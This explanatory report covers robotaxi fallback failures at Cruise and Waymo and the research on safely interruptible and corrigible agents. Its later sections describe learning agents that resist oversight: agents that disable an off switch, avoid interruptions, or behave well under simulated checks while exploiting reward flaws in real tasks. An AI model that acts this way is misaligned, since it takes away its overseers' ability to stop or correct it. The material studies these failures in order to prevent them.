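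Exponent's own figures are hard to reconcile with its statement that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. At that moment the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her. Braking at 0.44 g, the average it achieved after the impact, it could have stopped in about 7 m. If it had braked in response to the accident in the next lane, it would probably have stopped well short of her.

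### Why the robotaxi moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response after every collision. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the response depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

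The robotaxi had hit the woman with its front bumper, but its software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. Because the software ranked a side collision as less severe, the car started a pullover instead.

To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before contact, the woman was so low and close to the car that its lidar could detect little more than one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

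The car had also stopped consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect its response, because the collision software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible person. The car therefore drove off even though its software had allowed for the possibility that it had just hit someone.

An error in the car's map also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was meant to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and moved the car to find another. With a correct map, the robotaxi would probably have stayed still despite misjudging the collision.

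The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout the movement. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so the software seems to have worked as its designers intended, but with a wrong estimate of where she was.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement. About 3.8 s after the impact, a front wheel began to spin and the traction control intervened. The left rear wheel then turned by a different amount from the others, and two seconds later the software classified this as a malfunction of the car. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman notes that the car had entered a mode designed to slow it gradually.

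The robotaxi could have dragged her much further if its wheels had not happened to trigger a stop. Cruise's cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet (30 m) or a full block while looking for a safe place to pull over. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive said in an internal meeting the next day that it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet.

### What the remote staff could have done

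Nobody was watching the robotaxi continuously. Contractors in Arizona staffed Cruise's remote assistance centre, which received an automatic alert after a collision and then connected to the car's cameras and microphones. According to Koopman's timeline, they connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was pulling over.

According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car was already pulling over. These accounts are second-hand, since neither operator gave Quinn Emanuel an interview. Cruise told California officials that remote staff were connected during the manoeuvre and that the car had started it on its own.

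Assuming a connection took about 5 seconds, the staff could not have prevented the movement, because it began at least 1.5 seconds before they could connect. They could hardly have shortened it either. If an operator had connected 5 seconds after the impact, taken 2.5 seconds to understand the scene and then been able to stop the car at once, the command would have arrived at 7.5 seconds, when the robotaxi had already been slowing for 1.7 seconds. The command would have mattered much more if the wheels had not spun and the car had continued for 100 feet.

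A person in the driver's seat would have had a better chance of stopping the pullover. She would have felt the impact 1.83 s before the car moved again. If she had braked 2.25 s after the impact, the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in highly urgent situations, the pullover would have lasted less than half a second. Koopman argues that a safety driver could also have slowed the car before the first impact, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

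The simplest remedy would have been a longer stop. The robotaxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second, but ten seconds would have given an operator time to connect, look and refuse permission to move. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this after any collision. He also thinks a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath.

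An operator could still make the wrong decision. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor, based on information from the remote assistance centre, and took about two hours to raise the rating. The first clip the car sent to Arizona lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. An operator relying on it might have approved a pullover, but one who had seen and heard the woman go under the car would surely have refused.

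### A fallback is also a plan

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue. The name can be misleading because, as Koopman points out, the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another action might be safer.

Pulling over to this stop depends on predictions, just as ordinary driving does. Cruise's software had to estimate what the car had hit, where that object was, whether the space ahead was free and where the lane ended. It got several of these wrong, and a collision makes such errors more likely. Objects end up too close for the sensors to detect, people lie in positions that are rare in training data, and the tracking the software relied on a moment earlier may have failed. A fallback designed for these moments therefore needs to work with less information than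 is available in normal driving.

Cruise's fallback used the same tracking that had just lost the woman, so one error could both hide her from the car and trigger the manoeuvre that dragged her. The wheel sensors were a partly independent check because they measured the car's motion instead of its surroundings. But Cruise had not designed them to detect a person, and they reacted only after the car had dragged her several metres.

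Staying still unnecessarily would only have delayed the robotaxi's pullover, perhaps by ten seconds, whereas moving with someone underneath could cause an injury that nothing could undo. Once the car had stopped, the next irreversible step was starting the pullover, which the software could have postponed indefinitely.

This makes the pullover a better example of excessive autonomy than the Tempe crash. Unlike Uber's car, Cruise's was stationary and a person was about to connect to it, yet the software began a manoeuvre that could do serious harm, with no independent check. Parmar's confirmation step could have worked here if the car had needed permission to move after hitting anything that might be a person, whether or not the software predicted harm.

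The whole pullover took seven seconds, and the decisive error was about where the woman was at that moment. As in Tempe, the harm did not come from a long plan.

### When staying put is dangerous

Cruise had good reasons to want its cars out of the way, since a vehicle left in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance or fire engine. Smart Cities Dive reports that Cruise's taxis drew complaints about stranded vehicles almost from the start of the San Francisco service in 2022, and that they were also accused of interfering with emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly after a collision.

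The danger of standing still depends mainly on the road. At 25 mph, the limit on this street, a driver who takes 2.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 38 m to stop behind a stationary car. At 65 mph, the same driver needs about 143 m. On a motorway at night, a damaged car in the middle lane may well be safer if it moves at once, particularly when it has hit another car and no pedestrian could be nearby.

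These arguments are weak in the San Francisco case. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, next to a cycle lane behind flexible posts, and the Nissan had stopped beside it, so moving 20 feet forward did not clear the road. When rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the woman.

Always staying put after a collision would be as crude a rule as always pulling over. But when a car may have hit a person on a street with slow traffic, a short wait does little harm compared with the harm it can prevent.

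### The recall and the permits

The day after the crash, Cruise's leaders decided to keep the fleet running. The chief executive reportedly called the event an "edge case", a very rare combination of circumstances. He was probably right that it was rare. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

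At that rate, Cruise's cars would have had between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions on average in the roughly five million miles they had driven, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. To find it in advance, engineers would have had to ask what the pullover would do if the software misjudged where the victim was, and then stage or simulate that case.

Cruise stopped its driverless service on 26 October and recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems a week later. It said the updated software would have kept the robotaxi stationary on 2 October, but did not explain in the filing how the software determines when to stay still. If the update works by detecting people under the car, it still depends on the car's sensors. Keeping the car still whenever the position of a possible victim is uncertain would work even when the sensors fail.

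California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Cruise had to correct the deficiencies before it could resume operations. The DMV also suspended the permits because Cruise had not disclosed the pullover when it met the agency the day after the crash, although Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had at least tried to play the full video. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, two of which left out the dragging.

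NHTSA had also opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. The claim that the update would have kept the car still is therefore based on Cruise's own assessment, and there is no long record of driverless service to test it against.

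## Waymo vehicles waiting for human confirmation in the 2025 San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for a person to confirm that they could cross, whereas Cruise's car had moved without anyone's permission. So many taxis requested confirmation at once that the people answering could not keep up.

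Waymo ran about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's first public account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes request a "confirmation check" first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

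Waymo has not explained exactly what triggers a car's request for human confirmation. One plausible reason for the request is that a traffic light can look dark when the junction still has power. If only the lamps facing the car have failed, drivers on the cross street may have a green light. A car that treated the junction as a four-way stop could then drive into their path.

### What an assistant sees and can answer

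Waymo's remote assistants mostly answer questions from the cars. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the car sends live video from its exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its software has detected, and the assistant can rewind the video. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, the car might ask which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle. The assistant does not steer, and the software can reject a suggestion that looks unsafe.

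A car waiting for an assistant's answer keeps updating its view of the scene, and it usually resolves its uncertainty before the answer arrives. During the blackout, some cars did not manage this at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that cars unsure about crossing wait until an assistant has dealt with their request. A slow answer therefore kept a car where it was.

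### The evening of 20 December

The city gave its own account to the CPUC in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Together with Waymo's filing, they give this timeline:

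| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own depots are losing power |
| 5:00 pm | confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | an ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo car on the way |
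| 5:32 pm | firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 pm | the mayor texts Waymo about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | reports of stalled cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 pm | Waymo tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the CPUC's definition of a stop that the car cannot end without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops were ordinary traffic delays unrelated to dark signals. It has not published how long the stops lasted or how many of the 7,000 successful crossings came after a long wait.

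SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA did not report whether the ambulance's delay harmed a patient.

Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its first-responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. Moving a car manually can be quick when someone at Waymo is free to help. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car and nearly a minute more to switch off its software and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's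 remote human operators* (2026).

Waiting for confirmation does not explain every blocked street, since the car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before requests surged. Accounts of the later stalls differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, that most pulled over, and that 63 stopped in intersections to wait for instructions. In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the stalls to the volume of requests. The 63 cases may be the same as the stops that ended with staff retrieving the car (just under 4 per cent of 1,593), although Waymo says these included cars parked out of the way. Mobile networks failed in the blackout, so both causes may have contributed.

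### How a queue of requests grows

Assistants can fall behind quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the next vehicle to send a request will wait 15 minutes for an assistant.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to 10 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 10 vehicles a minute and takes half an hour to clear. This could be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service. Another may be that cars returning to a depot had more dark junctions to cross.

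In normal conditions, the same team would seem to have plenty of capacity. Suppose requests arrive at random and answering times vary around an average of 30 seconds (with an exponential distribution, the usual textbook assumption). Queueing theory then gives these waits:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait for a free assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.2 s |
| 18 | 90% | 20 s |
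| 50 | 250% | keeps growing until the surge ends |

On ordinary days, a company's cars need help at different times, because roadworks on one street do not cause a car across town to request help. A blackout causes hundreds of cars to send nearly the same request within an hour, so the average request rate is a poor guide to how many assistants the company needs.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting.

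### Response times and staffing

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, or fewer if part of the fleet is parked. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had sent one request at the same moment, and 70 assistants had taken 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The real wait could have been longer, because the assistants also serve other cities and can only answer the types of request they have qualified for.

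Waymo reports a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. This delay particularly concerned Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their assistants in February 2026. His report on their answers, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists average one-way delays from 100 to 300 milliseconds and warns that an assistant could be responding to an outdated picture. That concern is reasonable for a moving car, but signal delay did not hold up the cars in San Francisco, as a two-minute stop lasts 800 times as long as a 150-millisecond delay.

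The time until an assistant answers matters more here. Waymo told Markey in its letter that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but an average over all requests is little guide to the waits in the worst hour of the year. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help, and Waymo also withheld its official ratio of assistants to vehicles. Without these figures, regulators cannot calculate how large a surge the staff could handle.

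Other companies told Markey how they cope with a shortage of assistants. Aurora (2026) designed its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody answers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more staff or take robotaxis out of service. In the queue example, cutting the fleet by 60 per cent would reduce requests from 50 a minute to the 20 that ten people can answer, but only if the operator acted before the queue had formed.

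Waymo's cars also have a fallback for when they lose their connection: they drive on and find a place to pull over. This fallback may not start in a car whose request is waiting in a queue, because that car is still connected. If it doesn't, a car with no connection could leave the junction sooner than one waiting in the queue.

### What Waymo changed and what officials want

Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more information and make fewer requests. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

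These changes address blackouts, but cars can get stuck for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

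The CPUC asked Waymo for the number, length and causes of the stoppages, their effect on emergency services, and its plans to prevent more. Waymo supplied some of the figures but argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. SFMTA disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stall and for how long.

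California's DMV was working on standards for how responsive remote drivers must be, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted companies to prove that their cars could cope with an earthquake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and signal delay, and require companies to report on the assistants' work.

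### Is it safer to wait?

For a single car at a dark junction, stopping needlessly is usually safer than crossing by mistake. A car that crosses when it should not may hit someone within seconds, whereas a needless stop can end as soon as an assistant answers. This is the argument for the human approval that OWASP recommends.

But a car waiting in a traffic lane is in other people's way. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance can do irreversible harm, and the victim may be someone the car's sensors never detected. Hundreds of cars that each wait a minute at a junction can also block a fire engine's route, even though one car doing so would only be a nuisance.

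Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, concludes that the cars needed less human checking. The 7,000 successful crossings give his view some support, although Waymo counted them itself and some may have come after a person answered a car's request. Human answers can also be wrong. According to Markey's report, NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Assistants may be more likely to make such mistakes when the queue is long, since Waymo judges them partly on how quickly they handle requests.

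Requiring fewer confirmations still gives the cars more autonomy. When Waymo's staff mark a region as blacked out, one human decision replaces hundreds of separate checks. This removes most of the queue, but nobody checks the occasional junction where the cross street still has a green light, so the cars would have to recognise that danger themselves. A compromise would be to drop the check only where the software detects that cross traffic is stopping, and to give every other request a time limit, after which the car turns onto another street or pulls over if it can do so safely.

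Confirmation would probably do more good after a collision, when a wrong movement can be deadly. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars alert an assistant to a collision within about a tenth of a second but are designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". Cruise's car dragged a woman during a manoeuvre of this kind. Waymo's software may well check for people near the car before it moves, but a short wait for an assistant would add an independent check, and collisions are too rare to create a queue like the one in San Francisco.

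## Safely interruptible agents: the theory and its limits for planners

A stop command protects people only if the machine does nothing to avoid it. A machine that keeps learning while it operates could start to avoid stops, because it usually gets less reward when someone stops it. There is no evidence that the cars in Tempe and San Francisco worked against their supervisors.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns a bigger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot learns that trips outside often earn nothing, so it may stay inside and sort, even though nobody intended that change.

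A machine can also learn to avoid being stopped without tampering with the switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each earns a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. The passenger in the front car sometimes brakes, but not when the other car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. The rear car therefore learns to follow closely, which keeps both cars moving fast. When it snows, the front passenger is afraid to brake even though his brake still works.

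### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. Their scheme has three parts. A trigger $I$ determines when to interrupt the agent, for example when an operator presses a button. An interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ then takes over and may make the robot stand still or back away from an edge. The third part, $\theta_t$, is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect at time $t$. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy and $h$ is everything that has happened so far, the probability of action $a$ becomes

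$$\mathrm{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h)+\bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

An interruption therefore changes the agent's action, while the task and its rewards stay the same.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any trigger and any interruption policy, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 lets its own policy become as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Interruptions may change what the agent does when they occur, as long as they don't change what it learns to do in the long run.

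The probability $\theta_t$ starts below 1 because the agent has to explore. If an operator stopped the robot at the door every time, the robot would never learn what fetching boxes is worth. Orseau and Armstrong allow, for example, the schedule $\theta = 1-1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts the robot's visits to a situation. On the hundredth visit, the robot would still have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a stop command, which no operator of a heavy machine could accept. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules guard against someone trying to interrupt at every step, and that a faster one may work in practice.

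A robot that has finished learning does not need this concession. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the best policy for the uninterrupted task remains safely interruptible whatever the value of $\theta$, so a robot with a fixed policy of this kind can obey every stop. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe a simulated agent that finished training before anyone used its stop button. When a simulated operator began to use the button, the agent did not disable it, although its total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655. For agents that are still learning, Riedl and Harrison propose switching the agent's sensors and controls to a simulation during a stop, so that it continues to collect reward there while a person moves the real robot. The simulation would have to be realistic enough that the agent could not learn to tell the two apart.

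### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

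Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor where driving on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, and an operator stops it half the time. Leaving aside $r$ and $\gamma$, the Q-learning target is always 10, because driving on is still the highest-valued action in the table even when the operator prevents it. The Sarsa target is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the estimate settles around 5 and the corridor looks like a poor choice. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe-Sarsa, a variant that draws the next action in the formula from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the operator imposed.

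Their proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. These assumptions fit a simulated warehouse much better than a public road, where a car cannot return from a fatal crash to try something else. The result also covers each agent separately. In the two-car example, the rear car learns from interruptions to the front one, even if each car uses a safely interruptible method. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by discarding the experience from interrupted steps, which works if the cars can detect each other's interruptions.

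### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small test of interruptibility. An agent moves one cell at a time through a warehouse towards a goal. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor, where people often have to turn the agent off to stop it hitting workers. To represent this, one corridor cell has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by stepping on a button, but this requires a longer route.

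Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes six steps and the route over the button takes twelve. The direct route then earns 44 points if nothing stops the agent and about −100 if it is stopped in the corridor, or −28 on average. The route over the button always earns 38, so an agent that maximises its reward disables the switch. Leike and colleagues instead judge the agent on a hidden score that counts the reward from uninterrupted episodes, which is 44 for the direct route and 38 for the route over the button.

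They call this score an imperfect test of safe interruptibility because it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

### Why the learning objective matters

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa comes from the objective each method optimises. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to whether a method learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or can learn about another one (off-policy). But in Langlois and Everitt's setting, where someone or something may change an agent's chosen actions before they take effect, an on-policy version of Sarsa ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning.

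A method that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward takes overrides into account and may learn to avoid them. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the most successful, work this way. Methods that assume the agent will carry out its own best action at every future step ignore overrides. Examples are Q-learning and value iteration, which computes the best policy from a known model.

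Langlois and Everitt also trained agents in the off-switch gridworld and in another where drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes many later moves random:

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Sarsa, using the agent's own next choice | no | yes |
| Sarsa, using the action actually taken | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

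Every method failed one of the two tests. An agent that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores the effect of the whisky, because both change its actions after it has chosen them. For a robot, the whisky could represent a manoeuvre that damages its own steering.

A designer can avoid this dilemma by recording changes caused by damage differently from changes caused by a supervisor's stop. For damage, the designer records the action the agent intended, so the agent learns what tends to follow from that intention, including any loss of control. For a stop, the designer records the stop itself, so the agent learns only what stopping does.

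In another of their tests, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and blocked it if it exploited a flaw in the reward. The Q-learning agent tried the exploit in both simulation and the real task, so the supervisor caught it. Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, even though it received less reward, because its failure exposes the flaw. A person who approves a robot's plans by watching simulated rollouts faces a similar risk if the robot's training rewarded it for passing such checks.

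### Planners that predict a stop

A planner can avoid a stop it has never experienced if its model predicts the stop. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10 or a detour worth 8. On the short route, a supervisor stops it half the time, and the trip is then worth 0. A planner that predicts the stop calculates the short route's expected value as $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$ and takes the detour, while one that assumes nobody will stop it takes the short route. With these numbers, the detour has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a stop exceeds 20 per cent.

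Standard model-predictive control plans as if nobody will intervene. In the first section's formula, each predicted state follows from the planner's own action, and no term represents a supervisor's command. A controller that models only physics should therefore take the short route.

A planner that uses a learned world model could come to avoid places where people interrupt it. Suppose the planner orders a robot to drive on down an aisle, a supervisor presses stop, and the robot stands still. If the training data pair the planner's order with this result, the model learns that driving on in that aisle often fails, and the planner starts to favor other aisles. If the data instead record the stop command that the robot carried out, the model learns only that stopping makes the robot stand still. Engineers who train world models on recordings that include human interventions should therefore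 check whether the data contain the planner's order or the command the robot carried out.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for an idealised planner that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small changes, this planner is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that any loss vanishes on average over time. No computer could run it, and it needs ever longer bursts of random actions to explore. The proof shows that even a very capable planner need not resist interruptions, but it doesn't give engineers a practical way to build a robot.

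Ignoring stops also has a drawback. In the gridworld, people stop the agent because it might hit someone. A robot that learns nothing from this will return to the same corridor, and someone will have to stop it again. If the detour in the delivery example keeps the robot away from people, it may be the better route. A good planner should treat a stop as information about what people want, without trying to prevent people from stopping it again.

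### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that treats a stop as information. The robot works for a person but is uncertain how much a proposed action is worth to her. This value, $U$, is negative if the action would do harm.

The robot can act at once, which is worth $E[U]$ on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A person who knows $U$ and decides rationally allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops the robot if it is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from deferring to her, compared with the better of the other two options, is

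$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0).$$

This gain is never negative, because $\max(U,0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0. It is positive whenever the robot considers both benefit and harm possible.

Suppose a robot plans to enter an aisle. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to $U=+10$ and 0.1 to $U=-20$, the case where someone is working there. Acting at once has an expected utility of $9-2=7$. Waiting has an expected utility of 9, because the person supervising the robot allows the action if the aisle is clear and prevents it if someone is there. The gain of 2 equals the expected harm that she prevents.

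If the loss from waiting exceeds 2, the robot does better to act at once. At a loss of 0.5 per second, for example, the person has four seconds to answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that waiting loses nothing, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) states that their main result depends on this assumption. It is reasonable for a robot parked at the entrance to an aisle but does not hold for a car in a traffic lane, where waiting can delay an ambulance.

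Human attention is also limited, as Waymo's queue showed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use scarce human oversight, without requiring the agent to infer what the person wants.

### When deferring does not pay

Waiting is worth less if the person makes mistakes. If the person in the aisle example gives the wrong answer one time in five, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $0.8\times9-0.2\times2=6.8$. That is less than the 7 from acting at once, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer. With these values, acting at once is better when the error rate is above about 18 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool without an adult.

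A slow person reduces the gain too. Suppose the robot has to keep moving while it waits, and the person's stop prevents the harm in only half of the dangerous cases. The gain falls from 2 to 1, before subtracting any loss from waiting. If the stop always comes too late to prevent the harm, the gain is zero.

A robot that is certain about $U$ also gains nothing by asking, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that deferring is never optimal for such a robot if the person sometimes errs. For example, if the robot is sure an action is worth 10 and the person allows it 95 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5 on average.

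Misplaced certainty is a serious problem for planners with learned models, because the robot calculates the gain from waiting using its own probabilities. If the true chance of harm in the aisle is 10 per cent but the model puts it at 0.1 per cent, the robot computes a gain of 0.02 instead of 2. It will then not wait, even when the penalty for waiting is only 0.5. The game deals with uncertainty about what people want, but the software in Tempe was wrong about where a pedestrian was going, and making it less sure of human preferences would not have corrected that prediction.

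Designers could make the robot more uncertain overall, but it would then be worse at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot with too much uncertainty defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

Garber and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which is that the robot may know things the person does not. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code fits. All four combinations are equally likely:

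| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person and an assistant that shares her goals do better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. The assistant could safely leave every decision to her if it could tell her everything it knows. A car can send a remote supervisor its camera images, but sharing and explaining everything its sensors detect would take longer than many emergencies allow.

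### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently looked for ways to build agents that accept being stopped even when they are sure of their goals. They call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to change any goal so that the agent shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, and otherwise pursues the goal. This avoids a weakness of the off-switch game, which assumes the robot already tries to serve the person's interests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) identifies a small set of utility functions that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game.

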